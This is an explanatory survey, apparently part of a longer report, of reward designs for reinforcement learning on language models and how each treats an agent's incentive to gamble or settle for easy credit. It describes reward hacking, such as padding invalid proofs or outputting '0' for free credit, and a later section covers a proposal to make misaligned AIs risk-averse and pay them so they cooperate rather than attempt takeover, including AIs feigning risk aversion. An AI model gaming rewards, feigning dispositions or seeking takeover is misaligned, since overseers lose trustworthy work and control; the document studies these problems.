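Sometimes it is better to apply the transform to the reward for each step, because a single bad moment matters, such as hitting a wall. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) apply risk aversion this way in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. In one version, rewards above a threshold count only up to the threshold, and shortfalls below it count several times over. That would discourage an agent from any step that breaks five checks at once, but the agent could still gamble with its final total by other means.

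### What GRPO leaves of the curve

GRPO can cancel much of a transform's effect. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO's advantages don't change when the same constant is added to all rewards or when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive constant. In a group of two attempts, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them, so every increasing curve gives identical training. As groups become very large, an attempt's advantage approaches its reward minus the expected reward, divided by the standard deviation, so the curve's shape does affect training.

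The same limit as for pass/fail rewards therefore applies to any group with only two different scores. In the earlier group of eight, with one gamble among seven sure plans, the advantages are the same under the square root as under linear credit. The gamble between ten checks and two, which the square root was meant to discourage, still has an average advantage of zero, and the ten-or-none gamble still averages about +0.5. Without the division by the standard deviation, the square root would give the ten-or-none gamble an average advantage of about −0.15.

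The concave transform does discourage gambling once gambling is common. In a very large group where half the attempts take the ten-or-none gamble, the gamble's average advantage under the square root is about −0.24. With small groups, training can therefore reduce gambling when it is common but increase it when it is rare, which would leave a policy that gambles some of the time.

Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit under GRPO, which they ran with groups of five. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on untransformed scores, its win rate against the starting model fell from about 68% to 52% while the scores kept rising. With the centred sigmoid, it ended near 62%. For Qwen3-4B, the untransformed reward did slightly better, at 84% compared with 81% for the sigmoid. They attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO having no critic to destabilise. GRPO's normalisation could also explain it, since it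 already limits how much any one extreme score can count.

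## Concave functions of success rates and of resources

The concave functions discussed so far apply to the score of a single attempt. A trainer can also apply one to the model's success rate on each prompt, which changes which prompts training concentrates on but doesn't remove the incentive to gamble. A third option is to train the model to value its own money and computing power according to a concave function. This can make an agent cautious, but only about its own resources.

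### Success rates across prompts

Let *p* be the model's chance of passing a given prompt. Ordinary pass/fail training maximises the average of *p* over all prompts. Some methods instead maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

MaxRL, short for maximum likelihood reinforcement learning, maximises the average of log *p*, the log-likelihood of a pass. The two objectives are closely related, as a standard series shows:

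log *p* = −[(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + …]

The term with the power *k* equals (pass@k − 1)/*k*, so raising log *p* means raising pass@k for every *k*, with less weight on larger *k*.

Both objectives are concave in *p* (for *k* of at least 2), so an extra percentage point of success raises them more on a hard prompt than on an easy one. Suppose a single logit controls the success rate on each prompt. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes that logit up.

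| Objective | Prompt passed 5% of the time | Prompt passed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| pass@8 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| log *p* | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training pushes about five times harder on the 50% prompt. Under pass@8, the push is 17 times harder on the 5% prompt.

Concavity in *p* does discourage one kind of unevenness, differences in success rate between prompts. Suppose one model passes each of two prompts half the time, and another always passes one and never passes the other. Both have an average success rate of 0.5, but the first model's average pass@8 is 0.996 and the second's is 0.5.

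None of this helps to choose between plans for a single task. In the ten-check task, the sure plan has *p* = 0 and the fair gamble has *p* = 0.5, and every increasing function of *p* is higher at 0.5 than at 0. Even the reckless plan, which passes all ten checks one time in ten, has a pass@8 of 0.57, compared with 0 for the sure plan.

Pass@k also weakens the incentive to replace a gamble that passes half the time with a more reliable plan. Under the ordinary objective, a plan that passes nine times in ten scores 0.4 higher than the gamble. Under pass@8 it scores only 0.004 higher, because eight tries at the gamble almost always include a success. The logarithm of the success rate doesn't have this drawback, since the difference under it is 0.59.

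### Training that seeks risk on purpose

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, made training risk-seeking to widen the range of solutions a model tries. A pretrained model already strongly favours certain solutions, and they argue that standard training mostly sharpens this preference. Success on single attempts rises, while pass@k stalls or even falls. Their method, Risk-Sensitive GRPO, replaces the average reward on each prompt with

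(1/β) × log E[e^(β*r*)]

Here *r* is the reward and E is the average over the model's attempts. When β is close to 0, the expression is close to the average reward. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward any attempt can get, and as β becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest.

With a pass/fail reward, the formula becomes (1/β) × log(1 + *p*(e^β − 1)), which is concave in *p* when β is positive. The objective is therefore risk-seeking about the result of an attempt but concave in the success rate, so it too shifts effort to hard prompts. With β = 4 and a group of eight attempts, if only one passes, its advantage is 1.52, compared with 0.875 without the exponential (Jiang and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to about 3.0 instead of 1.75. If seven of the eight pass, the total falls from 1.75 to about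 0.5.

In a small simulation, Jiang and colleagues gave a policy 100 actions with fixed rewards. The policy started concentrated on an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. Under ordinary training, it stayed at 0.6, much like the stalling on middling answers described earlier. With β at 4 or more, it reached the best action, although very high values of β slowed it down. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method improved pass@k for five language models and maintained or raised their single-attempt accuracy.

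Every action in the simulation had a fixed reward, so escaping from 0.6 involved no gamble. The next table applies the formula to the ten-check task, which does involve one.

| Objective | Sure plan, pass/fail | Fair gamble, pass/fail | Sure plan, partial credit | Fair gamble, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (β = 4) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
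| Risk-averse (β = −4) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Under the pass/fail reward, even the risk-averse objective prefers the gamble, because the gamble never earns less than the sure plan. Under partial credit, the preferred plan depends on the sign of β. A risk-seeking objective restores much of the advantage that the gamble loses under partial credit.

The exponential also weakens penalties for damage. Because e^(β*r*) can't fall below zero, however negative the reward, the transform restores the floor that a penalty was meant to remove. Under ordinary pass/fail training, a penalty above 50.5 deters the gamble that destroys the database 1% of the time. With β = 4, that gamble's value stays at about 0.83 even if the penalty is 50 million, while the sure plan is worth 0.

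### Weighting the worst outcomes

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes its objective as risk-averse, though the objective is also meant to increase exploration and effort on hard questions. The method groups questions into bundles and scores each bundle by its number of correct answers. Training gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores differences among the highest-scoring ones. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that this slows the loss of variety in a model's answers. It also reports higher scores than GRPO on mathematics, code and reasoning about images, for single attempts and pass@k.

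The opposite labels refer to different risks. Jiang and colleagues seek variation between attempts at the same prompt. RiskPO guards against low scores across bundles of prompts, which come largely from questions that are hard for the model. RiskPO doesn't deter gambling on a task either, because the sure plan adds nothing to a bundle's score. Replacing it with the gamble can raise the score but never lower it.

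*RA-RLHF*, the method in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), applies the same general idea to a learned score to reduce rare harmful responses. It concentrates training on the worst outcomes, using the conditional value at risk (CVaR) described earlier. On the lowest-scoring prompts, its model earned a higher average reward than any comparison model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach fixes the degree of caution during training, and proposes a single model whose caution users can adjust afterwards.

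Training on only the worst fifth of runs can remove the gamble's advantage, but the result depends on how runs are scored. In those runs, the fair gamble passes two checks and the sure plan passes six. Under partial credit, the sure plan scores 0.6 and the gamble 0.2. Under the pass/fail reward, both score 0, and no improvement changes the agent's preference until some plan earns the reward in more than 80% of runs.

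### Attempts that a user can throw away

Rewarding the best of many attempts makes sense when a user can discard the failures, as with a proof, but not when the agent works on a live database. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the records, eight attempts have a 7.7% chance of destroying them at least once, and pass@8 does not measure that risk.

However, a risk-seeking objective doesn't necessarily make an agent reckless. If trainers run the attempts on disposable copies, the objective may only teach the model a wider range of solutions. Jiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models became no less accurate on single attempts. But those results are from mathematics, where a wrong answer does no damage, so they can't show whether the same models would take more risks as agents.

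Training for one purpose can shift a model's attitude to risk elsewhere. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. Because this was a different kind of training and it made models more cautious, the finding does not predict what risk-seeking training would do.

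### Diminishing returns to money

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a June 2026 report from the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose deliberately making AIs risk-averse. The AIs would have diminishing marginal utility in resources such as money and computing power, so each extra dollar would be worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

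Thornley and MacAskill are concerned about a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI might try to seize control even if it would probably fail, because it expects its developers to modify it or shut it down anyway. It has little to lose, like an agent already getting the minimum reward. They suggest paying AIs for their work, so that a failed rebellion would cost them future income.

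Paying a risk-neutral AI enough would be hopelessly expensive. If it valued resources linearly and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe as payment. A risk-averse AI would settle for far less. The report's main example uses the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. The sure $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316. No amount of money has a utility above 1, so even the whole universe is worth barely more than $1,000.

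Suppose this AI gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it. It prefers cooperation if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

where *x* is the payment. An offer with a present value of $394 is enough, which the report converts into a wage of about 10 cents a day. The condition has a solution only because the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. If it put the chance of payment at 49%, no offer would be large enough.

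This utility function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so the AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already owns. A trainer can therefore judge those choices without knowing what the AI has earned before or expects to earn later. By contrast, an agent rewarded with the square root of its score becomes more willing to gamble as its total rises.

The coefficient 0.01 determines how cautious the AI is. If it were ten times larger, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and buying its cooperation would take about $3.94 million.

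### Cautious with money, reckless with the task

An AI with this utility function could still gamble on the ten checks. If a user pays it $100 for a full pass and nothing otherwise, the sure plan earns it nothing, so it takes the gamble. If the user pays $10 for each check passed, the sure plan has a utility of 0.451 and the gamble 0.407, so it takes the sure plan. Like a concave transform of the score, a concave utility function discourages the gamble only when there is partial credit.

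Thornley and MacAskill regard this dependence on pay as useful. They compare their AIs to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Similarly, a user could pay a risk-averse AI so that it acts as if it were risk-neutral about the user's wealth.

Their more familiar training methods include describing the AI as risk-averse in the documents that set out its intended character, and training it on hypothetical choices. In a more ambitious method, Resource Lottery Training, the trainer offers the AI choices with small, real stakes, such as between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The trainer rewards the choice that fits the target utility function, then runs the chosen lottery and lets the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

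Another method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, keeps an existing training task and its reward but also pays the AI so that its expected utility increases linearly with its expected reward. For a reward *r* between 0 and 1, one way to do this is to pay −100 × log(1 − *r*/2) dollars, which makes the AI's utility exactly *r*/2. This could teach the AI to be cautious about money while it learns the task. But the payments leave the ranking of plans unchanged. With a pass/fail reward, the AI would receive about $69 for a full pass and nothing for six checks, so it would still learn to gamble on the task.

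### Objections to risk-averse AIs

Critics of the proposal argue that it might only postpone rebellion until the AI is strong enough to be confident of winning. Thornley and MacAskill accept that deals stop working at that point. They expect less powerful AIs to come first and hope to pay those AIs to reveal their goals and help align later ones.

Some critics would rather have risk-neutral AIs attempt a takeover early and fail, because a failed attempt would be a more convincing warning than a confession obtained through a deal. But an AI attempts a takeover only if it sees some chance of success, so waiting for this warning means risking a successful takeover. Critics also suggest that a cautious AI with hidden goals might be too wary to accept a deal.

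Paying for work also invites gaming, because if nobody can tell good safety research from bad, an AI gains as much from research that merely looks good. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, or payment after several years, when people can judge the work better. They calculate that the $394 rises to about $633 for a payment five years away.

They also acknowledge that a strongly risk-averse AI that cares directly about human welfare could refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. They therefore advise against combining this utility function with a goal of maximising welfare, and favour AIs that follow instructions within set limits.

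The most serious uncertainty is whether training an AI to be risk-averse would work. A misaligned AI could pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real opportunity to take over. Even if the AI isn't pretending, developers can train it only on small gambles, but they need it to be risk-averse when the stakes are enormous.

### From small prizes to astronomical ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested that step with hypothetical gambles in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on choices with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it a choice between "Cooperate", which had a higher chance of a smaller prize, and "Rebel", which had a lower chance of an astronomically large one. Before this training, the model chose "Cooperate" about 2% of the time.

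| Training method | Cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | about 70% |
| Learning to prefer the risk-averse answer in each pair | 52% |
| Adding a "risk-averse" signal to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The effect held across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. They conclude that risk aversion can generalise, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even with the best methods, the model chose the wrong option in about 30% of cases.

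The task is easier than its span of 98 orders of magnitude suggests. With the target utility function, $1,000 has a utility of 0.99995, so larger prizes add almost no utility. When no option can lose money, the right choice at high stakes is the one most likely to pay a substantial prize. The model has to keep ignoring the size of the prize as the numbers grow, but the arithmetic gets no harder.

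*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* also found that training could produce a shift in a model's risk attitude that lasted beyond the training examples, whereas prompt instructions mostly failed to do so. In those experiments, learning from pairs of answers worked better than imitation, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result, so the best method seems to depend on the model or the task.

### Training a cautious character

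In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote 12 versions of a first-person description, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the utility function. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the description in its prompt. The student wrote responses without the description, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's.

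The 960 training prompts were open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. None used the test's format, in which a model chooses from a list of options with stated probabilities. The table gives the percentage of risk-averse choices, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last column shows results for the best of three methods from Zhang and colleagues, which trained models on the test's format at low stakes.

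| Model | Untrained | Best character training | Same description in the prompt | Best training on the test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 54 | 85 | 69 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 86 | 87 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 39 | 86 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 91 | 88 | 89 |

Character training worked very well on the Gemma models and much less well on the Qwen models. The figures are slightly inflated, because each is for the best of 12 versions, chosen by its score on these same tests. Prompting also produced strong results, in contrast to its failures in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. One possible reason is that Dhoot and colleagues instruct the model, in their description, to write out the expected-utility calculation before choosing.

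The pattern reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format by placing the decision inside a larger task, asking for a tool call instead of an answer, replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or letting the model divide a budget freely. Averaged over these four formats, the character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on the test format. On the Gemma models, the best older method did better than character training.

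The results for Gemma-4-31B show that a high score can hide a crude rule. After character training, the model was right every time in three of the new formats and never in the fourth, where it had to choose how much of a budget to put into a favourable gamble. It typically answered "0" without calculating, although the right share was usually between 8% and 69%. In a separate test of calibration, it turned down all 64 favourable gambles, which it had accepted before character training. It had become too cautious to be useful, like the simulated agent that learned to bet nothing when it trained only on its worst runs.

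The risk aversion also spread unevenly across resources. This model's share of risk-averse choices rose from 23% to 81% for gambles with computing time, but only from 21% to 26% for gambles with a user's money, and it stayed at 15% for gambles with human lives. The small rise for the user's money may be intended, since under the description the model should be cautious with its own resources and follow the user's preferences with the user's. One of the older methods raised the figure for the user's money to 81%, making the model cautious where, under the proposal, it shouldn't be.

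These tests show that a trained attitude to risk can carry over to larger stakes and unfamiliar formats, though the extent varies widely between models. All the money was hypothetical, and no model had to do a task with a pass mark. A model that declines a risky bet in a questionnaire might still choose a hasty rewrite when only a full pass earns reward.

Character training had one unwanted effect on all four models. It strengthened their preference for immediate reward over later reward. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share of short-sighted answers rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on the description. This matters because Thornley and MacAskill rely on delayed payment for the work that is hardest to check, and an impatient AI would demand more for waiting.

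## Gates, baselines and schedules that protect partial credit

Trainers who want to give partial credit without making it too easy to earn often keep the reward curve unchanged and add a rule about when the credit counts. A gate withholds credit until some condition is met. Other designs subtract what a trivial answer would earn, give harder checks more weight, or phase out partial credit during training. All of these can reduce the reward for settling for a partial solution or faking one, but several do so by bringing back a threshold.

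### Credit that depends on a right answer

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a model that raised its reward for approved behaviours while its answers got worse. The problem stopped when the behaviours earned reward only to the extent that the answer was correct. It recommends adding such a gate instead of adjusting the weights of the competing rewards.

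*ReCode* (2025) likewise rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program passes its tests, because adding the two rewards let the model raise its reasoning score without writing better code. *H²R* (2026), a method for mathematics, gives any response with a wrong answer a reward of 0. Without that gate, 34.2% of incorrect responses received high scores for their reasoning. When a problem states the claim to be proved, a model can copy that claim as its conclusion and pad the proof with invalid steps.

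These gates block credit for convincing failures, but they also restore the pass mark. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, uses the formula

0.10*F* + 0.25*A* + 0.75*A* × *S* × (1 + 0.15*C*)

*F* scores correct formatting, *A* is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, *S* measures how well the steps match a reference, and *C* scores consistency between the last step and the answer. If a right answer means passing all ten checks, the sure plan earns only the 0.10 for formatting. A successful gamble with perfect scores elsewhere earns about 1.21, so the gamble averages 0.66. Even if the judge gives the gamble's steps no credit, success earns 0.35 and the average is 0.225, still more than the sure plan's 0.10.

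A graded gate doesn't have to create a jump. Suppose the reward is the share of checks passed, multiplied by a behaviour score that is the same for both plans. The reward is then linear in checks, so the fair gamble earns no more on average than the sure plan. The gate in *What Broke & Why* combined F1, a graded measure of how well an answer matches the reference, with SiLU, a curve that multiplies a number by its sigmoid. SiLU is slightly convex between 0 and 1, so applying it directly to the share of checks would favour the gamble, with an average reward of 0.42 against 0.39 for the sure plan.

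A gate also needs to open often enough for the model to learn. *What Broke & Why* warns that when the correctness score is near zero on almost every attempt, the gate blocks everything, and the model gets no more information than it would from a pass/fail reward on a task it always fails. It suggests training on worked examples first, adding partial credit, or beginning with easier tasks.

### Credit that depends on a valid process

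A trainer can also reverse the gate and reward a right answer only if the reasoning is valid. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this with synthetic arithmetic problems. A program generated each problem from a graph of quantities and their dependencies, so another program could check every step of a solution exactly.

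They built a small model, with 100 million parameters, and first trained it on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested the model on problems with 15 to 20. One reward was a mixture:

0.2 × (right answer) + 0.8 × (share of steps correct)

The strict alternative gave 1 if the answer and every step were correct, and 0 otherwise. Adding process checks raised single-attempt success on the longer problems by 4% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues report that the mixture best balanced right answers with consistent reasoning, and that the strict reward brought further gains.

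The test counted a solution as correct only if all its steps and its answer were right, which was also the condition for earning the strict reward. This put a model trained only on final answers at a disadvantage, and the gain doesn't show that process checks led to more right answers. The training problems also suited a strict gate, because the model could already solve some of them. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on problems with 17 to 20 operations, and the reward barely rose.

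The two rewards treat a gamble differently in the ten-check task. Suppose each check corresponds to one step, and each step in the gamble is valid unless its check fails.

| Reward | Sure plan | Fair gamble | Gamble's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| Strict | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the strict gate, the reward jumps by as much as it does under pass/fail. The gate does reject one kind of gamble, the lucky guess, because a guess leaves out steps or gets them wrong. If the checker also rejected a hasty database rewrite, that gamble would earn nothing even when it passed all ten checks. But the sure plan would earn nothing either, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the sure plan.

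The mixture also avoided the empty answers that PRMs have rewarded. Its process score is the share of the reference solution's steps that the model gets right, so a missing step counts as wrong and extra steps don't raise the score. This scoring requires a complete reference solution, which few real tasks have.

### Credit that depends on breaking nothing

A gate can protect existing work while still allowing partial credit for new work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an agent on 1,700 tasks, of which 1,000 involved changing an existing program. Hidden target tests measured the requested change, and protected tests measured whether the old features still worked. The reward was the share of target tests passed, or 0 if any protected test failed. An agent that passed 3 of 12 target tests and every protected test earned 0.25,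 while one that passed all 12 target tests but failed 1 of 100 protected tests earned 0.

With ten target checks, the sure plan earns 0.6 under this rule, and a fair gamble that breaks nothing earns the same on average. The gate therefore keeps the main benefit of partial credit while stopping an agent from breaking old features to add new ones.

However, the protected tests are graded together as pass/fail, so breaking even one reduces the reward to 0. Suppose a careful change always breaks one of 100 protected tests, while a hasty one breaks none half the time and 50 the other half. If both pass every target test, the careful change earns 0 and the hasty one averages 0.5. An agent that expects to break one protected test therefore loses no further reward by breaking more.

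The gate is also a weak deterrent to rare damage, because failing it removes only the credit the run had earned. Suppose one protected test detects the loss of the database records, and the gamble destroys them 1% of the time. The gate lowers the gamble's expected reward from 0.6 to 0.594, so the agent prefers the sure plan. But if the gamble passed an average of 6.1 checks instead of six, the agent would still prefer the gamble.

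Mehta and colleagues used this reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. Its success rate rose on all six benchmarks they tried, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On DeepSWE, where the task is to add new features to existing programs, it rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. They didn't train a version without the gate, so it's unclear how much the gate contributed to these gains.

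Mehta and colleagues also compared the model's work before and after training on tasks that it had newly learned to solve. One task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without removing anything visible. The original model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components. The trained model listed what had to stay before it began editing, and it kept both components. The gate rewards this behaviour, but they chose their examples from the trained model's successes.

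### Subtracting what a trivial answer earns

Suppose an agent can pass two of the ten checks by submitting the program it was given unchanged. A trainer can subtract those two checks and rescale the score, so that passing *n* checks earns (*n* − 2)/8, with a floor at zero. Doing nothing then earns 0, and the sure plan earns 0.5.

But a fair gamble that passes all ten checks with probability 0.6 and none otherwise earns 0.6, so the floor has revived gambling. Without the floor, passing no checks would earn −0.25, and the gamble would average

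0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.25) = 0.5

That restores the tie. Only gambles that risk the free checks gain from the floor, so the gamble between ten checks and two still earns 0.5, the same as the sure plan.

The ten-or-none gamble's lead grows with the number of free checks, *b*, and equals 0.4*b*/(10 − *b*). That is 0.1 for two free checks and 0.4 for five. With six, the sure plan earns nothing and the lead is 0.6, as large as under a pass mark at ten. The floor also hides when an agent has broken something that already worked, which is the only way to score below the untouched program and which a trainer would want to see.

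Removing the floor also has a drawback. Without it, the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount and rescales them all equally, so plans keep their order and GRPO would train the model the same way as it would without the subtraction.

In the earlier example, the program that only prints "0" earned 0.2 for running, while an honest attempt averaged 0.18. Subtracting 0.2 and rescaling gives the printing program 0 and the honest attempt an average of −0.025, so the agent still prints "0". If rewards are also floored at zero, a crash no longer scores below the printing program, and the honest attempt averages 0.1. Here the floor stops the agent from settling for easy credit, but only by making the reward pass/fail again. Subtraction without a floor helps only when some other option has a fixed reward. For example, if handing the task back earns 0, the agent no longer gains by submitting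 the untouched program instead.

Mehta and colleagues choose target tests that fail on the original program, so an agent that changes nothing earns 0. Their gate still acts as a floor. If two of the ten checks are protected and eight are targets, the sure plan earns 4/8, or 0.5, while the ten-or-none gamble still earns 0.6.

A minimum reward can also weaken a penalty. In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model earned credit for progress on a problem whose answer was 117, and 0.6 for the known near miss of 118. To stop it from repeating early steps to collect more credit, the trainers subtracted 0.3 from solutions that went in circles without reaching 117, but they didn't let the reward fall below zero. A circular solution with 0.1 in credit would therefore lose only 0.1, and one with no credit would lose nothing.

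### Paying more for hard or hidden checks

The earlier example of weighted checks showed that rewarding hard checks more discourages settling but makes gambling attractive again. *RefineRL* (2026), a method for competitive programming, counts the tests a program passes before its first failure and squares their share of the total, so that later tests add more reward than early ones. If the sure plan's six passes all come before its first failure, it earns 0.36, while the fair gamble earns 0.52 on average.

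A trainer can set the weights from the model's current pass rates instead of fixing them in advance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that easy tests can dominate the reward because there are so many of them. On 53% of the problems in one training set, an 8-billion-parameter model already passed more than 90% of the tests in over 80% of its attempts.

Their method, VeRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and calculates the share of attempts, ρ, that pass each test. The test's weight is approximately

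e^(−αρ)/*N*(ρ)

The numerator is larger for tests that the model rarely passes, and α controls how much larger. The denominator, *N*(ρ), is a smoothed count of the tests with similar pass rates. Dividing by it makes fifty tests of the same difficulty together count about as much as one test alone.

A policy that takes the fair gamble a tenth of the time and otherwise follows the sure plan passes the four hard checks 5% of the time and the six easy ones at least 95% of the time. With α = 1 and the weights scaled so that a full pass earns 1, the sure plan earns about 0.29 and the gamble 0.55, so training favours gambling.

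As the policy gambles more, it passes the hard checks more often and some of the easy ones less often, so their updated weights move closer together. The gamble's lead shrinks, but it reaches zero only when the policy always gambles, at which point both plans earn about 0.69.

Fixed weights would keep the gamble's lead at 0.26 throughout. They also become outdated as the model learns. Wang and colleagues observed that moderately difficult tests became easy during training. A weight based on the original pass rate would still give extra reward for such a test after the model had mastered it.

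The experiments suggest that correcting for the number of similar tests matters. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates when it could revise each program up to three times after seeing the test results.

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| More weight on hard tests | 35.2% | 30.3% |
| Same, corrected for number of tests | 37.6% | 31.1% |
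| Same, plus a reward for a full pass | 40.4% | 33.1% |

Partial credit explains only part of the difference between the first and last rows. Without it, but with the other changes kept, the method scored 34.7% on Codeforces. The best version also includes a completion bonus, which is one of two reasons it favours the gamble.

Giving extra weight to hidden checks is safer. If the agent can see five of the ten checks, it can hard-code answers to those but not to the other five. Suppose only the hidden five count and they are a random sample of the ten. The sure plan and the fair gamble then each pass three of the five on average, so neither has a lead. The gamble leads again if the trainer hides mainly the hard checks.

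### Starting with partial credit and ending with pass/fail

A schedule uses partial credit early, when full passes are rare, and moves to a stricter reward later. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, tried this on TravelPlanner, in which an agent uses search tools to plan a trip within a user's constraints and common sense. Their most generous reward gave one point for each of five measures:

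- the share of common-sense constraints met
- the share of the user's constraints met
- meeting all the common-sense constraints
- meeting all the user's constraints
- meeting every constraint of both kinds

The second stage dropped the two shares, and the third kept only the last measure. A plan in an invalid format earned 0 at every stage. The table shows the percentage of test trips that met every constraint, averaged over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

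| Reward in training | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All five measures | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| Whole categories and full pass | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
| Full pass only | 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| All three in sequence | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

The smaller model needed partial credit and did worse when the trainers took it away. The larger model did about equally well under every reward. Its average was highest with the schedule, but the differences were not statistically significant.

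Zhu and colleagues state that all these rewards have the same optimal policy. This is true if the agent can find a plan that meets every constraint, since that plan earns the maximum under each reward. If the agent can't reliably find one, the rewards can rank its remaining options differently. Suppose the ten checks form two categories of five, and the sure plan passes three in each. Under the first-stage reward, which is the most generous, the sure plan earns 0.24 out of a maximum of 1. The fair gamble earns 0.54 if its failures pass one check in each category. The gamble earns more because three of the reward's five measures are all-or-nothing, and in the later stages the sure plan earns nothing.

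In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) compared two schedules for training a 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on school mathematics problems. One gave the graded reward full weight for the first 50 steps, then raised the weight on the pass/fail reward linearly from 0 at step 50 to 1 at step 150. The other started with the pass/fail reward and shifted to the graded reward over the same steps.

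The model trained on pass/fail throughout got 40% of test problems right, compared with 28% for the graded reward and 33% for each schedule. These results are weak evidence, because they come from one run of each kind and only 100 test problems. The graded reward was also a poor form of partial credit, because it rewarded predictable wording, length, and signs of step-by-step reasoning as well as closeness to the right answer. Sahoo found that the model quickly improved on the easier components but struggled to give more correct answers.

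If the graded reward were the share of checks passed, the gamble's lead in the first schedule would be half the weight on pass/fail. The lead would be 0 for the first 50 steps, 0.25 at step 100, and 0.5 from step 150 onwards. A schedule that ends in pass/fail therefore restores the original incentive to gamble.

The early stage may still help if the model learns to pass all ten checks reliably before the switch. On tasks the model still can't solve, the early stage can only delay the drift toward gambling. If the model gambles 1% of the time when the pass/fail stage begins, about 4% of groups of eight attempts will contain a successful gamble, which training will reinforce. The reverse schedule ends with no incentive to gamble, but like any switch to linear credit, it doesn't train away a habit the model has already learned.

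*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a milder schedule for a 3-billion-parameter model. The trainers first rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed. Once it could solve problems reliably, they added a reward for fast programs that passed every test. Because this reward is a completion bonus, it too favours gambling on any problem the model can't yet solve reliably.

### Separate ranges for right and wrong answers

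Trainers can also combine the two kinds of reward throughout training. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use a program to decide whether each answer is right, and a learned reward model to rank the right answers and the wrong answers separately. In one version, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right answers between 0.95 and 1.05, so a wrong answer can't earn more than a right one, however convincing it is.

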